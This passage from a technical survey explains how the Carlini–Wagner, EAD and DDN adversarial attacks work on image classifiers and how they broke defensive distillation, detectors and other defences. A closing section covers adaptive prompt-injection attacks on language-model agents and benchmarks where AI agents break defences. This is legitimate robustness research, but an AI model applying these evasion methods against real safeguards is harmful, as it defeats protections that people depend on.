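| Hinge on probabilities | 1.34 (78%) | 1.18 (79%) | 1.14 (79%) |
| Smoothed hinge on probabilities | 1.33 (53%) | 1.23 (54%) | 1.25 (54%) |
| F − 0.5, or zero if negative | 1.58 (73%) | 1.40 (74%) | 1.43 (74%) |
| −log(2 − 2F) | 1.11 (100%) | 1.18 (100%) | 1.22 (100%) |
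| Hinge on logits | 1.11 (100%) | 1.16 (100%) | 1.27 (100%) |
| Smoothed hinge on logits | 1.13 (100%) | 1.18 (100%) | 1.14 (100%) |

Carlini and Wagner called cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses and said the best and worst differed by a factor of three. In this table, cross-entropy's average perturbations are only 1.4 to 1.8 times as large as those of the logit hinge. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, whereas the three losses that use probabilities directly failed in 21% to 47% of cases.

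Those failures occur because a loss built on the probability of the correct class can be almost flat around the original image. With two classes and a margin of 10, that probability is 0.99995, and moderate changes to the logits barely change it. The gradient of the loss is therefore very small and gives the optimiser little guidance.

The loss −log(2 − 2F) also uses a probability, yet it matches the logit losses. With two classes, 1 − F equals 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin, so this loss equals log(1 + eᵐ) − log 2, which is the smoothed hinge on logits. The logarithm cancels the softmax's flattening effect, so the loss falls at a steady rate as the margin shrinks.

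Cross-entropy also uses a logarithm, but of F instead of 1 − F, and its slope changes greatly as the image approaches the boundary. In the one-pixel model with m = 10 and g = 20, the slope of log F at the original image is 20/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.0009, in magnitude. It grows almost exponentially as the margin falls, reaching 10 at the boundary, about 11,000 times its initial value. For small gradient steps to carry the image to the boundary, c must be at least about 40, compared with 0.05 for the logit hinge. But with c at 40, the weighted loss's gradient at the boundary is about 400 times as large as the distance term's opposing gradient, so the image overshoots the boundary.

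The negative cross-entropy also keeps falling after the input crosses the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that it has no lower limit, so making the correct class even less likely can lower the total objective despite a large increase in distance. Gradient descent then finds adversarial examples that the network misclassifies very confidently but that lie far from the original. The logit hinge avoids both problems in this example because its slope is constant up to the boundary and zero after it.

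### Keeping pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner replaced L-BFGS with Adam, which uses running averages of past gradients to set a separate step size for each value. Adam does not handle box constraints itself. They also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three gave equally good results, but Adam converged nearly ten times as fast.

The simplest way to keep pixel values in range is projection, which clips every pixel to between 0 and 1 after each step. This can work badly with optimisers that carry momentum between steps, because clipping changes the image but not the stored momentum. A second approach lets the stored pixel values go out of range and clips only the copy that goes into the network. A stored value can then drift well above 1, where small changes to it have no effect on the clipped image. Its gradient there is zero, so gradient descent does not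 lower it, even when a value below 1 would be better.

The approach they adopted introduces a new variable w for every pixel value and writes the altered image as

x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2.

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the image is valid for every w, and Adam can optimise w without constraints. However, pixel values near the ends of the range change slowly with w. The rate at which a value v changes with its w is 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01, and zero for an exactly black or white pixel. An exactly black or white pixel would also need an infinite w, so Carlini's code first moves the pixel values very slightly towards the middle of the range.

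The tanh variable mattered less than the loss. With the logit hinge, tanh gave an average perturbation size of 1.11, compared with 1.16 for clipping the input and 1.27 for projection. With the smoothed hinge, projection did about as well as tanh, and with cross-entropy, tanh gave the largest perturbations of the three methods.

The attack may not find the smallest perturbation, because gradient descent can settle in a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore also started the search from several random points in a ball around the original image, whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. These restarts reduced the average perturbation by 12%. The code in *l2_attack.py* starts every run at the original image, so users have to add the restarts themselves.

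### Asking for a confident mistake

An adversarial example that lies just across the boundary of one network may fall on the correct side of another network's boundary. To produce examples that transfer better, Carlini and Wagner added a confidence parameter κ to the loss:

f(x′) = max(highest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ).

The loss now keeps falling until the target class leads by κ. In the one-pixel example with m = 2 and g = 4, setting κ to 1 moves the solution from 0.5 to 0.75 and raises the threshold for c from 0.25 to 0.375. Because a positive κ pushes the solution past the smallest distance, Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when measuring that distance.

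Carlini and Wagner tested transfer with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the second network rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. These values of κ depend on the scale of the logits, as c does. If all logits were ten times as large, κ would have to be 200 instead of 20 to require the same confidence.

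### Rounding to whole pixel values

An image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the optimiser works with continuous values. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem first and then round each value to the nearest whole number. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, so when it weakens the attack, they repair the result with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time.

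Carlini and Wagner noted that earlier work had mostly ignored the rounding of pixel values to whole brightness levels. That was reasonable for a perturbation of 0.1 per pixel, or about 25 levels, but their own perturbations were much smaller. On ImageNet, the untargeted ℓ∞ attack needed an average change of 0.004, about one level, so rounding could easily erase it. They counted an attack as successful only if the image still fooled the network after rounding.

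### The ℓ∞ and ℓ0 versions

Replacing the squared ℓ2 distance with the ℓ∞ distance works poorly because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.5 and 0.499. The norm's gradient reduces the first change but does not stop the second from growing. The second may then become the larger, and the optimiser can keep alternating between them without making progress.

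The ℓ∞ attack instead penalises each change above a threshold τ by the amount of the excess, starting with τ = 1. Whenever it finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer bring every change below τ.

The ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack uses the ℓ2 attack to find pixels that don't need to change. After each successful ℓ2 run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel, which estimates how much the pixel contributed. It freezes the pixel with the smallest estimated contribution at its original value and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest. It stops when the ℓ2 attack can no longer change the label using the remaining pixels. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change, regardless of gradient, left 1.5 times as many altered pixels. The code in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini,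 2016) saves time by freezing several pixels per round and starting each run from the previous solution.

On MNIST, the ℓ0 attack changed 8.5 pixels on average when it could choose the easiest target class. JSMA, an earlier attack that adds pixels to the altered set instead of removing them, changed 17 or 20 depending on the version. The ℓ∞ attack had a much smaller lead, and on CIFAR-10, again with the easiest target, it did worse than a simple iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, with an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.0092 against 0.0078. Cinà and colleagues later placed it among the five worst of the ℓ∞ attacks they tested on CIFAR-10.

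### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that the Inception v3 network classified correctly. The table gives average ℓ2 distances. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image.

| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner, easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
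| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

(For ImageNet, the "easiest target" column is an untargeted attack, and the "hardest target" column aims at the class that the network considered least likely.)

DeepFool's perturbations were 1.6 times as large as the Carlini–Wagner attack's on MNIST, 5 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times as large on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack could make the network predict even the hardest wrong class to reach with a smaller change than DeepFool needed to reach any wrong class.

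The comparison somewhat favours the Carlini–Wagner attack over DeepFool. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the "easiest target" figure is the best of nine targeted attacks per image, each with its own search for c. Carlini and Wagner also wrote their own version of DeepFool, and versions differ in strength. DeepFool can even outperform the Carlini–Wagner attack, as it did in the ImageNet test of Rony and colleagues.

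The early version of the paper compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with L-BFGS, using random targets. The average distance was 1.51 on MNIST, compared with 3.24 for L-BFGS, 0.31 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.13, and 0.37 on ImageNet, compared with 0.80. L-BFGS also failed on 17% of the CIFAR-10 images and 18% of the ImageNet images. Both attacks minimise a distance plus a weighted loss, so the difference comes from the choice of loss and the details of the search.

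Another test started from a black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the MNIST network classify it as each digit. JSMA's inventors had run the same test with their attack, and a person could recognise the target digit in their results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. None of the Carlini–Wagner results looked like a digit. The recognisable shapes appeared because JSMA is a weaker attack and made larger changes than the misclassification required.

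The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although no attack took more than a few minutes per image. Carlini and Wagner gave no exact times because they had optimised some of the programs much more than others.

Later measurements suggest that the default settings often allow more computation than necessary. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, about one-ninetieth of what the defaults in *l2_attack.py* permit. On their undefended CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack still scored about 96% in three libraries, close to the best result of any attack. DeepFool scored 67% at most. But Carlini–Wagner scored only 85% in ART and 65% in TorchAttacks. The ART version made about three backward passes for every forward pass, which left it fewer optimisation steps within the limit. The TorchAttacks version stopped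 after about a fifth of the permitted passes.

### EAD, an attack for the ℓ1 norm

Carlini and Wagner provided attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but not for ℓ1. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, filled the gap by adding an ℓ1 term to the same objective:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Statisticians call this combination of ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties an elastic net, hence the name "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks". When β is zero, the objective is the same as in the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack. When β is positive, the attack tends to leave many pixels unchanged.

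The tanh variable and Adam do not handle the new term well, because the absolute value has a kink at zero, where most pixel changes should end up, and gradient steps tend to land on either side of zero instead of on it. EAD therefore works on the pixels directly. After each gradient step on the rest of the objective, it moves every pixel β closer to its original value, or restores the original value if the change was no larger than β. With β = 0.1, a proposed change of (0.3, −0.4, 0.05) becomes (0.2, −0.3, 0). EAD then clips the result to the valid range and adds momentum to speed up the search.

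Chen and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST with random targets. As β rose from 0 to 0.01, the average ℓ1 distance fell from 22.6 to 13.6 with the shrinking step, but only from 22.5 to 22.3 with the tanh method. With the shrinking step, the attack made bigger changes to fewer pixels, so the ℓ2 distance rose from 1.95 to 2.40 and the largest single change rose from 0.51 to 0.85.

The next table compares EAD at β = 0.001 with the Carlini–Wagner attack and with an iterative gradient attack for ℓ1. Each cell gives the average ℓ1 distance, then the average ℓ2 distance. EAD can return either the successful image with the smallest elastic-net penalty or the one with the smallest ℓ1 distance.

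| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 22.5; 1.97 | 13.6; 0.39 | 232; 0.71 |
| Iterative gradient, ℓ1 | 32.9; 2.61 | 17.5; 0.50 | 526; 1.61 |
| EAD, smallest elastic-net penalty | 17.4; 2.00 | 8.2; 0.50 | 69; 1.56 |
| EAD, smallest ℓ1 distance | 14.1; 2.21 | 6.1; 0.61 | 41; 1.60 |

All of these attacks except the iterative one succeeded every time. The iterative attack failed on 23% of the ImageNet cases. On ImageNet, EAD's ℓ1 distance was less than a fifth of the Carlini–Wagner attack's, but its ℓ2 distance was more than twice as large. A network's measured robustness in one norm can therefore poorly predict its robustness in another.

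EAD's examples also transferred better in one test, from an undefended MNIST network to one trained with defensive distillation. With κ at 50, nearly 99% of them fooled the second network, while the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate peaked at nearly 88% with κ at 40. Chen and colleagues warned that a very large κ can reduce transfer, because the optimiser may fail to find any image that reaches the required confidence margin.

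They also retrained an MNIST network after adding 9,000 adversarial examples made from 1,000 training images. The average ℓ2 distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed rose from 1.97 to 2.47 when the examples came from either attack alone, and to 2.51 when they came from both. Both attacks still succeeded every time.

EAD still performs fairly well. Cinà and colleagues ranked the Foolbox version fifth among ℓ1 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with average scores of 70% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on ImageNet. The ART version scored only 53.3% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the Foolbox version took 78 seconds, while the second-place attack took 339 seconds and scored 97.3%.

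## Defences overturned with the Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner first used their attacks on defensive distillation, a training method that had withstood the attacks known at the time. By the end of 2017 they had used the ℓ2 version against thirteen more defences and defeated all of them, although a few required noticeably larger perturbations.

### How defensive distillation works

Distillation began as a way to compress networks by training a small network to reproduce the class probabilities of a large one. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) gave both networks the same architecture and used distillation to make the second network harder to attack.

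The procedure adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax function:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T),

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. For the picture with logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −2 for "truck", they are 62%, 38% and 0.1% at a temperature of 1, but 34%, 34% and 32% at a temperature of 100.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

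1. Train a network on the labelled images at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the training images through this network at the same temperature and record the class probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

The recorded probabilities carry more information than a label. A handwritten 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", which shows it looks somewhat like a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected this information to stop the second network from fitting the labels too tightly and to make its output less sensitive to small pixel changes. They defined robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, but tested the defence with only one attack, JSMA. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89%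 to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. At the best temperatures, the gradients it relied on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

In training, the softmax divides every logit by 100. Confident predictions therefore require the distilled network to learn logits about 100 times as large as usual, and the softmax no longer divides them at test time. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

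Suppose an ordinary network with two classes has a margin of 2 on some image. The correct class has a probability of 0.88, and the gradient of that probability is about a tenth of the gradient of the margin. If distillation raises the margin to 200, the other class's probability drops to e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both this probability and its gradient to zero, and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in.

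This rounding stopped the L-BFGS attack, DeepFool and Papernot and colleagues' version of JSMA from working, since they all used the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner got L-BFGS working again by giving it a loss based on logits, and noted that dividing the logits by the temperature before the softmax would also fix it.

A logit loss still works because, as in the one-pixel example, larger logits do not move the decision boundary and only lower the penalty weight the attack has to find. DeepFool's step, if computed from logits, would not change, because it divides the logit gap by the size of the gradient.

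Rounding does not explain every failure. Another version of JSMA, which uses logits, also failed because it treats all logit changes as equally important. It will not alter a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if doing so also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. Larger logits make such conflicts worse. The fast gradient sign method still failed when the logits were divided by the temperature, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

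### Distilled networks under the new attacks

The three Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives average distances for random target classes.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. The MNIST results fit that conclusion, since the ℓ2 distance to the adversarial examples rose by only 25%. The rise of about 80% on CIFAR-10 is harder to dismiss in relative terms, but the resulting distance of 0.60, spread evenly over an image, changes each value by less than three of its 256 brightness levels.

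Carlini and Wagner also varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100. In the original experiments, JSMA's success rate on MNIST had fallen from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, and they saw the same pattern when they reran JSMA. With their ℓ2 attack, the correlation between temperature and distance to the adversarial examples was −0.05. A higher temperature made JSMA fail more often without moving the decision boundary further away.

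Carlini and Wagner also tested the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, using the confidence parameter κ to ensure that it misclassified them by a wide margin, and then ran them through the distilled network. All of them transferred at κ = 40, whereas full transfer between two ordinary networks needed only κ = 20. Chen and colleagues did not reach full transfer in their version of the test. A defence that only hides its gradients cannot pass such a test, so Carlini and Wagner asked designers of future defences to run it as well as a direct attack.

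The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that distillation can count as a form of gradient masking, and that its inventors later extended the method to deal with numerical instabilities.

### Ten ways to detect adversarial images

Some researchers gave up on classifying adversarial images correctly and tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

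- An unaware attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- A fully informed attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and tries to fool it and the classifier together.
- A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but not its parameters. This attacker trains a copy, attacks the copy and hopes that the results transfer.

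The table shows six of the detectors. The last column gives the average ℓ2 distance the fully informed attacker needed, with the distance for an unprotected network in brackets.

| Detector | Result against the unaware attacker | Distance for the fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST: detected 98.5% | MNIST: 2.26 (2.05) |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST: detected 98% | MNIST: 2.31 (2.05) |
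| Separate network that examines inner layers | CIFAR-10: detected 81%, with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: 0.227 (0.169) |
| Density of the last hidden layer's output | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 3.81 (2.05) |
| Disagreement under random dropout | Detected 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 3.68 (2.05); CIFAR-10: 1.1 (about a fifth of that) |
| Blurring before classification | Corrected 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase |

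The detectors in the first three rows are neural networks trained on earlier adversarial examples. Their designers assumed that new examples would share the same traits, which was true only while the attacker ignored the detector. A detecting network also has adversarial examples, and one perturbation can fool both networks. Hiding the parameters barely helped. Against the extra-class detector, the partly informed attacker succeeded 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an unprotected network. Tests against weak attacks had also made these detectors look more effective than they were. The one that examines inner layers caught 99% of the examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA.

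Three other detectors relied on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between images they explain. One of them assumed that adversarial images give unusual weight to the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly black in the original images and which attacks tend to lighten slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

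Another proposal gave the classifier only the first few patterns. With 25 patterns, a simple network was nearly three times as hard to attack as with all 784, but still easier to attack than almost any ordinary convolutional network. The remaining proposal applied the analysis to the network's inner layers, and its first stage caught 62% of MNIST attacks but also flagged 37% of ordinary images.

Two detectors assumed that adversarial images follow a different statistical distribution from natural ones. The first, a general test for such differences, could not tell 100 adversarial images from natural ones on MNIST, or 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The second, the density detector in the table, checks whether the last hidden layer responds to an image as it does to training images of the same class. On CIFAR-10, it rated 80% of the adversarial images as more typical than the originals. On MNIST, it forced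 larger perturbations, which people could begin to notice.

Defences based on blurring and dropout both assume that a small change to the image or the network can easily change an adversarial example's wrong label. This is often true of examples just across the decision boundary, but blurring offers no protection against an attacker who treats the blur as one more layer of the network. The dropout defence switches off random parts of the network and flags an image if the predictions vary too much. It still detected 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack, because the attack's objective included a measure computed from probabilities, and no penalty weight suited it. An attack with a new objective, built from the logits of several copies of the network with random parts switched off, succeeded 98% of the time.

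Dropout was the only one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. If they had stopped after their first attempt, dropout would have looked much stronger than it was. The fivefold increase in distance on CIFAR-10 comes from comparing two upper bounds, so a better attack might reduce it. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the designers had not released their code, and the originals may have behaved somewhat differently.

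### MagNet and two related defences

*MagNet* (2017) trains only on normal images to avoid relying on known attacks. Its detectors reject images that differ too much from the training data, and its "reformer" moves the rest closer to normal images to remove small perturbations. Its designers claimed protection only against attackers who know the classifier but not the defence's parameters.

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked MagNet without access to its parameters. They trained their own copies of its components, attacked those, and found that the examples also fooled the real defence. They then attacked two other defences with full access to their parameters. One adds random noise to the training images and caps the network's activations. The other, APE-GAN, uses a generative network to clean each image before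 classification. The table gives average ℓ2 distances.

| Defence | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, defended | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 1.64 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Noise and capped activations | 2.04 | 2.58 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| APE-GAN | 2.04 | 2.17 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The attack succeeded on 99% of images for MagNet on MNIST and on all images in the other cases. Carlini and Wagner report a gain in robustness of about 30% for all three defences, although the figures in their table range from 6% to 67%. After APE-GAN's cleaning step, the adversarial images were about a third further from the originals than before.

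### Why one strong attack is not enough

These results helped make the Carlini–Wagner attack a standard test, and designers began to cite surviving a standard run as evidence that a defence was secure. Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST image with a similar one from a generative network, seemed to pass easily. Its designers reported that the attack changed the label for under 5% of images on the strongest model and 30% on the weakest.

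In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner pointed out that the attack should have succeeded on every image, because it had no limit on distance and unlimited changes can turn any image into a picture of something else. A success rate below 100% therefore meant that the search had failed. The likely cause was that Defense-GAN runs its own optimisation on every image, and gradients computed through all those steps are unreliable. Using an approximate gradient, Athalye and his co-authors fooled the defence on 45% of images with small perturbations.

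Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking by design. The causes included randomness, steps without a useful derivative, and computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The attacks reduced that to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves alone. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and their claims stood.

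The paper lists other signs that something is probably wrong: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, random search finds examples that a gradient attack misses, or a larger budget does not raise the success rate. It also calls for an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works.

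Defence designers did not always interpret the request for adaptive attacks strictly. The robustness checklist in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) lists the standard Carlini–Wagner attack as adaptive, though it also includes an attack designed for the defended model.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They studied thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested against some kind of adaptive attack, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen.

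Some defences withstood the Carlini–Wagner attack only because their designers had aimed it at the wrong target. One defence compresses MNIST images before classifying them, and its designers claimed over 75% accuracy with 55 altered pixels. They had attacked the network without the compression, then compressed the resulting images. Tramèr and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack on the compression and the network together and needed to alter a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as for an undefended network.

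For other defences, the attack needed a different objective. One CIFAR-10 defence produced logits near 0 for the top class and near −200 for the others, much as distillation does. Dividing the logits by a constant, which undoes distillation, only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. An objective based on how this defence chooses its classes lowered it to under 0.5%.

Sometimes the designers had stopped testing too early. For an ensemble of networks with a reported accuracy of 48%, tripling PGD's step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and raising the number of steps from 10 to 250 reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different attack that moves along the decision boundary reduced it to zero. The designers had run many attacks, including Carlini–Wagner and EAD, but several were near-duplicates and most had too few steps.

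### What evaluators ask for now

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting a few varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, rather than many similar ones. The original evaluation of a defence called Sabre did not follow this advice, as it included no adaptive attack. It also showed 100 steps of PGD doing worse than a single gradient step, which is one of the warning signs identified in 2018. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) later broke Sabre by fixing one line of its code.

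*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade-long cycle in which adaptive attacks break one proposed defence after another. It names adversarial training as a defence that still holds up, though it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against other kinds of perturbation. Randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input, is provably robust, but usually only to perturbations too small for people to see.

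Researchers testing language-model agents have run into the same problem. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) found that most work on defending agents still tested against fixed attacks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that almost completely stops a fixed attack can fail about one time in three once the attacker adapts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore tests each defence twice, once against an attacker who does not know about it and once against an attacker who can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the attack.

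### AI agents that test defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) soon described an attempt to automate the search for such attacks. Language-model agents are another way to automate them, since they can read a defence's code and adjust the attack to it.

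*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents break image defences. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial examples within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on those examples falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

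In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real implementations, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real implementations as Sonnet despite scoring about the same on the exercises, so performance on clean teaching code did not reliably predict performance on real research code.

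In an earlier version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11 with an iterative attack. The agent never found a way around obfuscated gradients that pointed in useless directions. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. Running the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

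Carlini and colleagues caution that some implementations may be simplified or badly tuned, so success on the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken. The agents date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly revised existing attacks on language models and produced new algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods.

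## How the DDN and FMN attacks adjust the norm during the search

Much of the Carlini–Wagner attack's computation goes into finding the penalty weight. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best weight for each image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger weights than undefended ones.

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) has no penalty weight. Rescaling can give a perturbation any desired ℓ2 length, but there is no similarly simple way to move an image to the nearest point where the network misclassifies it. DDN therefore sets the length directly at every step and uses the gradient only to choose a direction. It then adjusts the length according to whether the network misclassifies the result.

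### One iteration of DDN

DDN starts from the original image with a radius ε of 1. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, scale it to length α and add it to the perturbation.
2. Multiply the radius by 0.95 if the network misclassifies the current image, or by 1.05 if it does not.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its ℓ2 length equals the new radius.
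4. Clip every pixel to its valid range. In their experiments, Rony and colleagues also rounded each value to one of 256 brightness levels.

The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. At the end, DDN returns the closest misclassified image from any iteration.

Cross-entropy's weaknesses in the Carlini–Wagner objective matter little for DDN, because DDN uses only the gradient's direction and sets the radius based on the predicted label rather than the value of the loss.

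Suppose the boundary lies 0.5 from the image and the gradient always points straight at it. The radius rises to 1.05 in the first iteration and then shrinks by 5% at a time, reaching 0.512 in iteration 15. In iteration 16 it drops to 0.486, which is too short to change the label, so DDN enlarges it again. Write γ for the 5% change. One step out and one step in multiply the radius by

(1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ²,

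which is 0.9975. The radius thus crosses the boundary back and forth while drifting inwards by 0.25% per pair of steps. After nine such pairs, DDN has a misclassified image at a distance of 0.5007. If each step out exactly undid the previous step in, the radius would alternate between 0.512 and 0.486, and the attack would never improve on 0.512.

In a real network, the perturbation also changes direction during these crossings. Once the sphere of radius ε just touches the decision boundary, the gradient and the perturbation point the same way, so only the perturbation's length changes from then on.

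Rony and colleagues derived the value of γ from the smallest change that an 8-bit image can hold, which is 1/255 in a single value. Rounding turns a change of up to 1.5/255 into 1/255, so the radius has to be able to fall below 1.5/255. A search that starts at 1 and shrinks in all of its K iterations ends at (1 − γ)ᴷ, which gives the condition

γ > 1 − (1.5/255)^(1/K).

For 100 iterations, the right-hand side is about 0.05. For 1,000 iterations, 0.005 would be enough, but Rony and colleagues used 0.05 for every run.

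### DDN against the Carlini–Wagner attack

The main comparison used 1,000 images per dataset and untargeted attacks on undefended networks. The full Carlini–Wagner search tried nine penalty weights with up to 10,000 steps each. Two shorter versions each had 100 steps in total, one using a single weight and the other dividing the steps among four. Each cell lists the average ℓ2 distance, the average number of gradients per image, and the time for all 1,000 images.

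| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 1.396; 54,007; 14 min | 0.154; 36,009; 30 min | 0.469; 21,309; 35 h |
| Carlini–Wagner, one weight | 1.592; 100; 2 s | 0.173; 91; 5 s | 0.986; 48; 5 min |
| Carlini–Wagner, four weights | 1.738; 100; 2 s | 0.192; 60; 3 s | 1.581; 63; 6 min |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.456; 100; 2 s | 0.150; 100; 5 s | 0.383; 100; 10 min |
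| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.424; 1,000; 15 s | 0.148; 1,000; 48 s | 0.362; 1,000; 1.6 h |

On MNIST, the full Carlini–Wagner search found perturbations about 4% smaller than those of the 100-iteration DDN, but used 540 times as many gradients. DDN's perturbations were slightly smaller on CIFAR-10 and much smaller on ImageNet. Its average perturbation norm on ImageNet excludes the 0.4% of images on which it failed. With 300 iterations, it succeeded on every image and the average fell to 0.375.

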